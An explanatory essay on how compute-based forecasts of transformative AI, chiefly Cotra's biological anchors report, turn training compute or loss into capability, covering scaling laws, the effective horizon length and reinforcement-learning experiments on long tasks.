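# How compute-based AI forecasts get from training compute or loss to capability

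## Why does a forecast based on computing power need an assumption about capability?

A compute-based AI forecast estimates when developers will be able to afford enough computation to train a system with a stated ability. These forecasts are usually about transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The best-known example is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Several later forecasts have kept its structure while replacing some of its numbers.

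Data and good ideas also matter to progress in AI, but only computation has a standard unit. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, gives another reason for basing forecasts on computing power in its guide to Cotra's report. Many methods that now work well had existed for decades but became competitive only when researchers got more computing power.

### Two quantities and the point where they meet

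Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP per second does 10^21 FLOP in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 essay on how Cotra's forecast has fared, puts the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, at about 10^23 FLOP. The totals range so widely that forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

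One half of the forecast is a curve of the compute available for the largest training run in each future year. Three trends push it up. Developers spend more money, each dollar buys more FLOP as hardware improves, and better algorithms get the same result from fewer FLOP. Forecasters fold the last of these in by counting effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms since a base year. If a new training method halves the FLOP that a given result costs, effective compute doubles even though nobody has bought a chip. (Some versions add a fourth trend, the length of time for which a company lets a single training run go on.)

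The other half is the compute requirement, which is the amount of training compute the transformative system would need if its developers had only the algorithms of the base year. The forecast date is the year the curve reaches the requirement. Karnofsky makes the same comparison in money in *Forecasting transformative AI*, where the date is when AI labs can first afford to train the system.

Nobody knows how much compute transformative AI requires, so most forecasters express the requirement as a probability distribution over FLOP. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is then the share of that distribution below the projected compute curve in that year. These distributions can be extremely wide. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that Cotra's covers more than 20 orders of magnitude.

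The two halves of the forecast rest on very different evidence. The curve is based on records of chip prices, company spending, and how many FLOP successive algorithms needed to reach the same score, though people interpret these records differently. There is no such record for the requirement, because nobody has yet trained a transformative system and counted the FLOP. A forecaster has to infer it from something else, and the obvious candidate is the most reliable pattern anyone has found in how language models respond to more compute.

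### What the scaling law predicts

A language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network predicts each token in an enormous body of text from the ones before it, while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions.

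Cross-entropy loss measures how bad the network's guesses are. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the whole text. A loss of zero would mean the network was certain of every correct token. A loss of 2.0 means the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct tokens was about 13.5%.

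Model size and the amount of training data determine training compute. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as much compute, or 4 FLOP. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes C ≈ 6ND FLOP.

To find out how loss depends on N and D, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at the AI company DeepMind, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. They fitted this formula to the results:

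$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

- L is the loss at the end of pretraining.
- N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the irreducible loss, the constant that L approaches as N and D grow without limit. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that would remain for a perfect predictor.
- A/N^α is the penalty for a network of finite size. A sets how large the penalty is, and the exponent α how fast it shrinks as the network grows.
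- B/D^β is the matching penalty for a finite amount of training text.

The two penalties together make up the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove.

The original constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and refitted the curve. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and the published exponents had lost accuracy in rounding. The refit gives an irreducible loss of E = 1.8172. The constants are A = 482.01 and α = 0.3478 for the size of the network, and B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658 for the amount of text.

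On a fixed compute budget, a developer who trains a larger network must train it on less text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best balance by substituting D = C/6N into the formula and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero. The best N is proportional to C raised to the power β/(α+β). Because α and β are nearly equal, parameters and tokens should grow at about the same pace, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. At this optimum, the reducible loss is proportional to C raised to the power −αβ/(α+β). With the refitted constants, that exponent is about −0.18, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining reducible loss.

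Even for predicting loss, this formula needs two qualifications. First, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the 20-to-1 ratio only minimises training loss for a fixed training budget. Developers often train a smaller network on far more text because it is cheaper to run afterwards, so two models with equal training compute can end at different losses. Second, when *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to smaller runs and checked it against larger ones, the errors grew as the gap in compute widened. A forecast of transformative AI extrapolates much further than any such test.

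### Why a loss figure does not describe an ability

The formula predicts loss but not capability, as two DeepMind models illustrate. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same number of FLOP. The refitted formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so the typical probability assigned to the right token is about 13.5% for Gopher and 13.9% for Chinchilla.

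Hoffmann and colleagues then gave both models MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. Chinchilla averaged 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. So the lower loss did go with higher scores, and by a wide margin. But the formula contains no exam score, and nothing in it would have told a forecaster to expect 7.6 points rather than 2 or 20. The researchers had to run the exam. (Competitive human forecasters had guessed in 2021 that the best score in June 2023 would be 63.4%. Chinchilla passed that more than a year early.)

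Despite its higher average score, Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic. In college mathematics it scored 32% to Gopher's 37%, although it was better at predicting the text in a separate collection of mathematics problems. Gaps of a few points on a single subject may be partly noise, so this is weak evidence that lower loss can harm an ability. It does illustrate that loss is an average over all text, in which an easy token after a comma counts as much as a digit that determines the result of a calculation.

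The gap is much wider at the scale forecasters care about. With a billion times Chinchilla's compute, the formula with the refitted constants predicts that the loss falls from 1.97 to about 1.82, leaving only 0.004 of reducible loss. The standard error on E alone is 0.03, so the last digits mean little. However accurate its constants are, the formula doesn't show whether a system with a loss of 1.82 could run a laboratory or a company.

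L(N,D) also covers only part of how developers now build systems, because it has no term for reinforcement learning or inference compute. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out responses, receives scores for them, and has its parameters adjusted towards whatever scored well. Cotra sketches an automated customer-service agent that is pretrained on web text, then trained on transcripts of real calls, and finally trained with reinforcement learning. Inference compute is the computation that a finished model uses while it works on a request. Using more of it, for instance on a longer chain of reasoning, can improve the answer without changing the model's parameters.

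### Four ways across the gap

To forecast when AI will automate a task, "we first need some way of mapping training compute to performance", according to Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*. Forecasters therefore need an assumption about how training compute or loss translates into a level of capability, which we can call a bridging assumption. They have used four main kinds.

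Cotra assumes that running a transformative model would take roughly as much computation as a human brain uses. She scales the amount of training with the effective horizon length, which is how much subjective time the model must experience before it's possible to tell whether a small change made it better or worse. Her median estimate of the training compute required ranges from about 10^31 to about 10^38 FLOP depending on that length, which she calls her biggest source of uncertainty.

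Epoch AI's Direct Approach rests on the argument that if nobody can tell a model's mathematics papers from those of human mathematicians, the model must be at least as competent as they are. It uses the reducible loss to estimate how much text a judge would have to read to tell the two apart, and so turns the scaling law into a threshold for training compute. Epoch AI treats this threshold as a soft upper bound, since there may be ways to reach transformative AI that need less compute than imitating people.

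A forecaster can also use direct judgement, stating a distribution that seems reasonable given everything known. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, kept Cotra's framework but replaced the anchors with his own estimates, according to *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*. Epoch AI's framework article likewise gives its author's personal distribution, centred near 10^32 FLOP with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude.

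A forecaster can leave out loss and extrapolate measured capability instead. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. A forecaster who extends that trend must still decide what time horizon is long enough for the capability being forecast. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites a guess from the AI Futures team, a forecasting group, that serious self-improvement by AI would start at a time horizon between a few weeks and a few months.

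### What an error in the requirement costs in years

Suppose that effective compute is C₀ today and grows by a constant factor g each year. It reaches a requirement R after log₁₀(R/C₀) / log₁₀(g) years. If the true requirement is ten times larger, the numerator grows by exactly one, whatever R was to begin with. This gives a simple rule:

$$\text{shift in years} = \frac{\text{orders of magnitude of error}}{\log_{10} g}$$

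If computing power grew fivefold a year, a rate invented for illustration, each order of magnitude of error would move the forecast date by about 1.4 years, because the base-10 logarithm of 5 is about 0.70. One standard deviation in the Epoch AI author's distribution would move the date by a little over four years in either direction, and the seven orders of magnitude between Cotra's lowest and highest medians would move it by ten.

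The rule holds only when growth is constant, and in most models it isn't. In Cotra's model, spending on a training run cannot exceed 1% of the largest economy's output, and hardware prices level off after falling by six orders of magnitude. As growth slows, log₁₀(g) shrinks and the same error shifts the date by more years. Dates therefore move most for requirements at the high end of a distribution.

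An error in g has a different effect, because it stretches or compresses the entire forecast time between today's compute and the requirement. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the lateness of Cotra's date mostly to this kind of error, particularly to algorithms improving faster than she expected. The essay also treats the requirement as less important, because the model's estimates barely change if you keep only the anchor that now looks most plausible, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days. That is a fair point about her weighted average, which happened to land near that anchor. It applies less to a forecaster who has to choose a single bridging assumption, since at the invented rate an error of five orders of magnitude in the requirement still moves the date by seven years.

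## How does the biological anchors model set the training requirement?

Cotra starts from the human brain because it is a working example of general intelligence. She asks how much compute developers would need to train a neural network roughly as powerful as the brain with 2020 algorithms. The network must be what she calls a transformative model, which Epoch AI explains as a single model that would have a transformative effect if people ran many copies of it.

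The inputs date from an early stage of large language models. Cotra recalls in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) that she did most of the work between May 2019 and July 2020, so GPT-3 had been out for about a month when she finished. She released the report as a draft and warned in her covering note, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that she hadn't pinned down many of the inputs well.

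### The formula

Most of her estimates come from one formula:

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

- F is the computation needed to run the model, in FLOP per subjective second. Her central estimate is about 10^16.
- H is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds per data point. She considers anything from one second to several years plausible.
- P is the number of parameters, with a central estimate of about 3 × 10^14.
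- K and α convert the number of parameters into the number of data points needed for training. K is about 1,700 and α about 0.8.

K P^α is the number of data points, H is the amount of experience in each one, and F is the compute used per second of that experience.

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second. For a model that reads text, this is about the time it takes to read three or four words. Using this unit removes the speed of the hardware from the calculation. If a model used a thousand times as many FLOP per second as the brain but also read a thousand times as fast as a person, it would use about as many FLOP per subjective second as the brain does.

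### From the brain to the size of the network

Cotra's central estimate is that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second. She multiplies this by ten because she expects the network designs of 2020 to be less efficient than the brain. Part of her evidence is a brief comparison by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who found that human technologies tend to use between ten and a thousand times as much energy to run as their natural counterparts. A factor of ten is at the low end of his range. She allows about three orders of magnitude of uncertainty on either side.

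To get from F to the number of parameters, she needs to know how many FLOP each parameter accounts for per subjective second. In typical networks, a parameter accounts for between 1 and 100 FLOP in each forward pass. She guesses that a transformative model would need between 0.1 and 10 forward passes per subjective second, partly because a synapse in the brain fires roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. She also notes that people speak about 2.5 words a second, read about four, and react to events in about 250 milliseconds, or closer to 100 for a fighter pilot. Those reaction times would mean four to ten passes a second if every pass produced an action.

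Multiplying the two ranges gives between 0.1 and 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. A model that runs on 10^16 FLOP per subjective second would have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. She settles on a ratio of about 30, which gives 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than her figure for the number of synapses in the brain.

This means that an error in F produces an error almost twice as large, in orders of magnitude, in the training requirement. If the model has to be ten times larger, each second of training takes ten times as much compute. The model also has ten times as many parameters, which need 10^0.8, or about 6.3, times as many data points, so the training requirement rises by a factor of about 63. An error of three orders of magnitude in F would change the requirement by more than five orders of magnitude.

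Capability enters this calculation through the assumption that a network about as large as the brain, trained on as much data as a network of that size needs, will be able to do roughly what a person can do. The formula includes no loss or test score. Cotra offers one check on the assumption. If network size is a fair guide to ability, the models of 2020 should have been much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, which she thought was not obviously wrong. This is a weak test, since it's hard to say what it would mean for a language model to be more capable than a bee.

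### How much data

For a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters, K P^α is about 6.5 × 10^14 data points, or roughly two per parameter. Because α is 0.8, the data requirement grows more slowly than the number of parameters.

For a network the size of DeepMind's Chinchilla, the formula gives about 0.8 trillion data points, while DeepMind used 1.4 trillion tokens. That is close for a rule fitted before Chinchilla existed, but the exponent looks too low for language. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* points out that the Chinchilla experiments gave a value of 1. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a network of 3 × 10^14 parameters would need 6 × 10^15 data points. This is about nine times Cotra's number and would raise the training requirement by almost one order of magnitude.

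### What the effective horizon length measures

The effective horizon length, the experience needed to tell whether a small change helped or harmed a model, depends on what the model is learning. When a network learns to predict text, the answer arrives with the next token, so the horizon can be as short as one token. If it learns to judge whether a sentence is true, the horizon might be the length of the sentence. If it learns to choose research projects, we might have to wait years to find out whether one version chooses better than another. (Strictly, the horizon is an amount of data. Measuring it in subjective seconds requires assuming that we know how long a person would take to process that data.)

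Total training compute is proportional to H, the horizon length. With a horizon of one hour, each data point requires running the model for 3,600 subjective seconds, and the formula assumes that the model needs as many of these data points as it would need one-second data points.

Putting in the central values gives:

$$10^{16} \times 1{,}700 \times (3 \times 10^{14})^{0.8} \approx 6.5 \times 10^{30} \text{ FLOP per second of horizon}$$

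With a horizon of one second, the requirement is therefore about 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP. A horizon of one year, or about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, gives about 2 × 10^38 FLOP. These figures roughly reproduce the range of medians that Cotra reports, from 10^31 to 10^38. The two calculations differ only in H, which accounts for the full gap of 7.5 orders of magnitude.

She divides the possible horizons into short, medium and long ranges. Each covers three orders of magnitude, and within each she spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale. The short range runs from one second to 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, with a median of 32 seconds. The medium range continues to a million seconds, or about 12 days, with a median of 8.8 hours. The long range ends at a billion seconds, or about 32 years, with a median of one year. (She gives the lower end of the long range as 8.8 hours, but this must be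 a slip. A median of one year requires the range to start at a million seconds.)

Ajeya Cotra's median training requirements are 10^31 FLOP for short horizons, 3 × 10^34 for medium and 10^38 for long. Epoch AI gives 10^32 for short horizons and 10^37 for long ones. Both sets of numbers may be rounded from the same result. The three ranges of horizon length are a factor of 1,000 apart and almost nothing else differs between them, so the medians should also be a factor of 1,000 apart, at about 3 × 10^31, 3 × 10^34 and 3 × 10^37.

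The central values give somewhat more than this, about 2 × 10^32 FLOP at the short range's median horizon of 32 seconds. The two need not match exactly, since she multiplies whole distributions instead of their central values. But the close agreement at one second is partly luck, because one second is the bottom of that range, not the middle.

### Why the horizon might be long

Neural networks need far more practice than people do. Professional StarCraft players train for a few years, but DeepMind trained its StarCraft program AlphaStar on 400,000 subjective years of play. OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 trained on 7,000. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 3,000 years to read, but in 2020 GPT-3 was much less useful than a person in almost any job that involves language.

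Cotra attributes this partly to stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, which makes the same simple kind of adjustment to the parameters whatever the data. A person, by contrast, can reason about what new information implies and change their mind accordingly.

She thinks a transformative model would need to learn about as efficiently as a person. She defines transformative impact as a roughly tenfold speedup in economic growth. To achieve that, a single model would have to take over a large share of existing jobs or do the hardest parts of science and engineering. Either way, it would keep encountering situations its training data did not cover. Decades of research have not made gradient descent dramatically more data-efficient, so she doubts researchers will soon design by hand an algorithm that learns as efficiently as people do.

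The alternative is meta-learning, in which a simple algorithm searches for a network that has its own, better way of learning. Evolution seems to have done something similar. Over hundreds of millions of generations, natural selection shaped the brain's structure, its motivations and the way it develops in childhood, and many animals can now learn tricks that their ancestors never needed. A generation typically lasted several months or years, and Cotra uses this length as her starting guess for how long it takes to tell which of two similar models learns better. She takes only the length of a generation from evolution, and doesn't claim that training would need as much computation as evolution did.

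She uses a smaller example to explain why meta-learning had achieved so little by 2020. How much would it cost to train a model that picks up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does? She sets the horizon at one hour. She also assumes a network somewhere between the size of a bee's brain and that of a mouse, with 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second:

$$3{,}600 \times 10^{11} \times 1{,}700 \times (3 \times 10^{9})^{0.8} \approx 2 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

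At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which she calls optimistic for 2020, this comes to about $200 million. It would not be surprising if nobody had spent that much on a model whose only skill was learning video games. (Her printed version of the sum has 10^11 where the number of parameters should be. That would give about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, so her answer of 2 × 10^25 must come from the 3 × 10^9 parameters in her text.)

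The example also weakens the argument from generations. Natural selection could favour better learners only after they had survived and reproduced, but a developer can score a model's learning as soon as it finishes a game. If an hour is long enough to compare two learners of video games, the horizon for other kinds of learning could also be much shorter than a lifetime. It would still have to be long for skills that take months to acquire. Cotra calls the generation length a naive default and gives several reasons the true figure could be lower.

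### Why the horizon might be short

Developers could shorten the horizon by having people judge the long-term consequences of actions. Small children mostly act for the immediate approval of adults, but the adults can approve of homework and tooth-brushing, which have benefits years later. Developers could likewise reward a model for actions that experts believe will turn out well, or train it to imitate experts. In both cases the feedback arrives within seconds or minutes. This only works where people know which actions lead to good outcomes, so it seems more promising for ordinary professional work than for research that nobody knows how to do yet.

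A second way is to build long decisions out of short steps. When people decide whether to sell a company, they reason in steps they could explain. A developer could train a model on steps of that size, chain many together to reach a decision, and then train the model to produce the final decision directly. DeepMind trained its board-game program AlphaZero in a similar way. The program searched through many possible moves, and its network learned to predict the results of the search.

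Some skills may also carry over from short problems to long ones. Cotra expects that a large enough network trained on sums of increasing length would eventually learn the rules of arithmetic, and could then solve sums far longer than any in its training data.

Other long-term behaviours may be so simple that a model needs few examples to learn them. Cotra's best evidence for this is OpenAI's Dota program. A game lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI trained the program with a horizon of about two minutes. It was so good at fast combat that it won despite mediocre long-term strategy. Still, quick reflexes matter more in Dota than in most work, and it's unclear how many valuable jobs could be done with mediocre strategy.

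Most real tasks need a mixture of short and long skills, so the effective horizon is an average over the training data. It depends heavily on what share of the data points have to be long. If 1% of them last a year, the average is at least three and a half days, even if the rest take no time.

Cotra also tries a model in which the number of data points falls steadily as the horizon grows. The horizons run in powers of ten from 1 second to a billion seconds. A fraction q of the data goes to the shortest horizon, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next, and so on. When q is 0.8, each horizon has a fifth as many data points as the one before, but each point is ten times as long, so the total time at each horizon doubles. The average horizon is about 15 minutes. When q is 0.2, each horizon has four-fifths as many data points as the one before, the total time grows eightfold, and the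 average is 4.4 years. Changing q from 0.8 to 0.2 therefore multiplies the training requirement by about 150,000.

Nobody knew in 2020 which value of q was closer to the truth, and Cotra reports that differing intuitions about this were an important source of disagreement among the people she spoke to. She first favoured long horizons but became very uncertain. She also expected developers to need time to build the tools for shortening horizons, so a horizon of a few minutes would be more plausible in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. Her model leaves this out and uses the same probabilities for H for every year.

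### Six anchors and their weights

The three ranges of H give three of Cotra's six biological anchors. The other three use a different biological quantity to set all or part of the amount of training.

| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in a human brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | The formula, with H up to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
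| Genome | The formula, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes and H of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | The formula, with H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon neural network | The formula, with H from 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | Not estimated | 10% |

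The lifetime anchor requires the least compute. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds does 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplies this by 1,000 because networks need much more data than people and because babies may be born with useful knowledge from evolution. She multiplies it by another ten after ruling out amounts of compute that companies could already afford. She still gives the anchor only 5% of the weight, mainly because it would require networks to learn far more efficiently than any she had seen.

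For the genome anchor, she replaces 3 × 10^14 parameters with 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes that described how to grow a brain, rather than through all possible brains. She doubts that researchers could quickly find such a compact design. She takes more seriously a looser reading, in which the genome indicates how many long data points an ordinary network would need.

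Even that reading fits poorly with the video-game example. If the size of the mouse genome determined the cost, someone could have trained the game-learning model for less than $3 million, but nobody had done so.

The evolution anchor is a very rough estimate that multiplies three numbers. Cotra assumes that about 10^21 animals were alive at any one time and that each performed about 10^4 FLOP per second, like a nematode worm. Over the 10^16 seconds since the first neurons, this adds up to 10^41 FLOP. The estimate leaves out the compute needed to simulate the animals' environment, which is negligible for a model trained on text but might not be for a rerun of evolution.

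Cotra sets the weights by judgement, starting with the anchor that requires the most compute. She thinks it about 90% likely that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough, largely because AlphaStar's entire training run used less computation than she estimates evolution performed in a single second. She puts 80% on the long-horizon network or an anchor that requires less compute. That 80% consists of 35% for the three anchors that require the least compute, 30% for the medium-horizon network and 15% for the long-horizon network.

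Epoch AI lists 15% for short horizons and 20% for long ones. Cotra's text gives 20% for short and 15% for long, and her running totals add up only with those figures.

The weights are open to considerable disagreement. Cotra says she can see how someone would put the 80% figure closer to one third, leaving about two-thirds of their probability on the evolution anchor or an even higher compute requirement.

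## Do longer tasks need proportionally more training?

Cotra's formula makes training compute proportional to the effective horizon length. This is partly true by definition, because the effective horizon length already includes the extra experience needed when feedback is rare or noisy. The claim becomes testable when she sets the effective horizon length by how long a task takes, such as an hour-long game or an animal's lifetime.

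The most direct test is by Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) at OpenAI. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, they varied the horizon of a simple task and measured how much more training the task needed at longer horizons.

### A scaling law for games

Reinforcement learning usually has no cross-entropy loss, and game scores don't improve smoothly with compute. In the shooting game StarPilot, an agent earns one point for each enemy it destroys and ten for reaching the end of the level. It needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20.

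Hilton and colleagues replaced the score with a measure they call intrinsic performance, the least compute with which any network in the same family can reach the same average score. If averaging 15 points takes at least 10^15 FLOP, then every agent that averages 15 has an intrinsic performance of 10^15 FLOP, even if its own training used more.

They used three kinds of environment. Procgen is a set of simple video games, from which they took StarPilot and two others at an easy and a hard level. Dota 2 is a much more complex battle game, which they ran with one player on each side. In the third environment, the network labels handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images. Once they left out the earliest part of training, intrinsic performance I followed the same formula in all three:

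$$I^{-\beta} = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N} + \left(\frac{S_c}{S}\right)^{\alpha_S}$$

N is the number of parameters, S is the number of steps the agent takes in the environment, and the other symbols are fitted constants. As in the formula for language models, one term penalizes a small network and another penalizes too little experience.

The formula also gives the best network size for each compute budget C. That size grows as C^x, where x was between 0.40 and 0.65 for Procgen, about 0.76 for Dota 2, and between 0.66 and 0.80 for MNIST. Hoffmann and colleagues had found an exponent of about 0.50 for language.

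These exponents affect Cotra's data term, K P^α, rather than H. Compute is proportional to network size times experience, so for an exponent x, the experience needed grows as network size to the power 1/x − 1. Her α of 0.8 corresponds to an x of about 0.56. The measured exponents, which range from 0.4 to 0.8, correspond to values of α from 1.5 down to 0.25.

The largest Dota 2 network was roughly six orders of magnitude smaller than Cotra's transformative model. Extrapolated over that distance, the highest and lowest exponents give data requirements that differ by 7.5 orders of magnitude, as much as the difference between a horizon of one second and one of one year. Hilton and colleagues advise against taking their exponents literally, because they didn't tune a separate training schedule for each compute budget. They think careful measurement could give an exponent of about 0.5 everywhere,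 but they call their results inconclusive.

### Lengthening the horizon of a simple task

In the MNIST environment, the network sees a random digit, earns one point if it gives the right label, and then sees another random digit whatever it answered. The true horizon is one step. The researchers lengthened it artificially by changing how the training algorithm assigns credit. At a horizon of h = 1, each answer gets credit only for its own reward. At longer horizons, it also gets credit for later rewards, multiplied by a discount rate γ for each step of delay:

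$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{2}{h+1}$$

At h = 256, the longest horizon tested, the discount factor γ is about 0.992, so a reward that arrives 100 steps later counts for 46% as much as an immediate one.

Since an answer has no effect on later digits, all of this extra credit is noise. The algorithm may reinforce a wrong answer because several right ones happened to follow it. The rewards at different steps are independent, so the variance of the noise is the sum γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ and so on, times the variance of a single reward r:

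$$\text{Var(noise)} = \frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2}\,\text{Var}(r) = \frac{1}{4}\left(h + \frac{1}{h} - 2\right)\text{Var}(r)$$

The noise is zero at a horizon of h = 1. At h = 256, its variance is about 64 times that of a single reward, and doubling the horizon from there roughly doubles the variance.

To decide how to adjust the parameters, the algorithm estimates a gradient, the direction of change that would most improve the reward, from a batch of samples. Part of the variance in that estimate comes from the task and doesn't depend on h. The rest comes from misplaced credit and grows with h. Averaging over c times as many samples divides the variance by c, so a larger batch can cancel the extra noise. The number of samples needed to reach a given level of performance should therefore be:

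$$\text{samples} \approx a + b\,h$$

Here a and b depend on the network and on the level of performance, but not on h.

Hilton and colleagues checked this by counting the steps each network took to reach 99% accuracy at horizons from 1 to 256. The number of steps was roughly a constant plus an amount proportional to the horizon, though the fit was worse for short horizons and large networks. At very short horizons, the number of steps even fell as the horizon grew, which they suspect was due to poorly tuned settings.

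The term b h dominates at long horizons, where Cotra's proportionality holds, but the constant a dominates at short ones, so lengthening the horizon there adds little to the training needed. The constant seems to have been large in this experiment. According to the fitted equations, the compute budget at which a 500,000-parameter network is the best choice is only about four times higher at h = 256 than at h = 1. That factor is uncertain because some of the long-horizon networks had not trained long enough to give a reliable fit.

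A large constant could move a forecast by years. If, for illustration, the two terms were equal at a horizon of one hour, going from a one-second to a one-hour horizon would only double the training requirement. Going from one second to one year would multiply it by about 8,800, instead of the 32 million expected without the constant. The difference is 3.6 orders of magnitude, or about five years if computing power grows fivefold a year. Hilton and colleagues say it is unclear whether the constant is negligible for any realistic set of tasks.

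The experiment leaves out most of what makes long tasks hard. It lengthens the period over which the algorithm assigns credit without making the task itself harder. The agent never has to explore, for example by trying many sequences of actions before it earns its first reward, and it never has to master one skill before starting on another. Long tasks that require either could need far more than proportional training. On the other hand, later rewards in a real task carry information about earlier actions, unlike in this experiment.

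The combined effect of such differences can be large. A network of a given size needs around 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on MNIST with h = 1. For comparison, earlier work found that generative models need about 20 times as much training on small images as on language. Hilton and colleagues consider the horizon a plausible cause of the Dota 2 figure, but Dota 2 and MNIST differ in so many other ways that the horizon's share of the factor of 2,000 is unknown.

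### What pretraining could save

Hilton and colleagues roughly estimate that a person would need 50 to 500 hours of Dota 2 to match what an extremely large network could learn from 5 billion steps. That makes people about 100 to 1,000 times more efficient. But people already know a great deal before they start playing, whereas all the networks studied started with random parameters. The researchers expect the gap to be smaller for networks with some pretraining.

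A language model might likewise learn most of the skills a long task requires by predicting text. If it can already read code, write code and explain error messages, training on week-long software projects only has to teach it to combine those skills. The total experience it needs is then the pretraining data plus the number of long examples multiplied by their length.

With Cotra's central values and a one-second horizon, pretraining would take about 6.5 × 10^14 subjective seconds. A million week-long tasks would add 6 × 10^11, or less than 0.1%. A billion of them would nearly double the total. The extra training needed for a long horizon depends mainly on how many long examples the model still needs after pretraining, and we can't get that number from the formula.

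In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence that the number isn't zero. They gave a language model with 3 billion parameters chains of school maths problems, in which each answer supplies a number for the next. The model solved 83% of single problems. If its errors had been independent, it would have solved 69% of two-problem chains and 57% of three-problem chains, but it solved only 35% and 20%. Carrying results from one step to the next seems to be a separate skill, which the model hadn't learned well enough from pretraining.

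The next experiment compared several ways of using reinforcement learning, with a reward only for a correct final answer. Training on single problems raised the score on single problems to 87%, but the score on five-problem chains rose only from 3.6% to 3.9%. Training only on five-problem chains resulted in a score of 1.5% on those chains. A curriculum that progressed from single problems to five-problem chains raised the five-problem score to 9.8%. This is still low, but the curriculum also raised the score on two-problem chains from 35% to 59%.

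Training only on long chains fails because almost every attempt earns no reward. A model that gets each step right half the time completes about one ten-step chain in a thousand. Motwani and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that the batch size needed for a useful update grows exponentially with the number of steps. Under a curriculum that starts with short chains and lengthens them, the batch size grows only in proportion to the number of steps, because the model has mostly mastered the earlier steps before it meets a longer chain. Longer chains also need more stages of training, so the total amount of training probably still grows faster than the chain length.

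The proof assumes that the skills for different chain lengths don't interfere with one another and that the model doesn't forget skills it learned earlier. In a further experiment, replacing some of the long chains with short ones gave about the same accuracy, but the model had to train on more text in total. A developer with too few long examples can apparently compensate by using more compute.

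Other work on language models supports this. *R-Horizon* (2025) also builds composed problems for training, arguing that reinforcement learning on isolated problems doesn't prepare models for long sequences. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on household tasks in a text-based simulation completed 77% of tasks that need at most four actions and 54% of those that need more than seven. During training, over 73% of its attempts gave it nothing to learn from. Many had completed part of the task but earned the same zero reward as complete failures.

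The choice of training algorithm matters too. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots on recordings of up to a billion steps, a thousand times the usual amount. None of the four standard methods solved all four tasks, and every method failed completely on the hardest one, which required a long sequence of cube moves.

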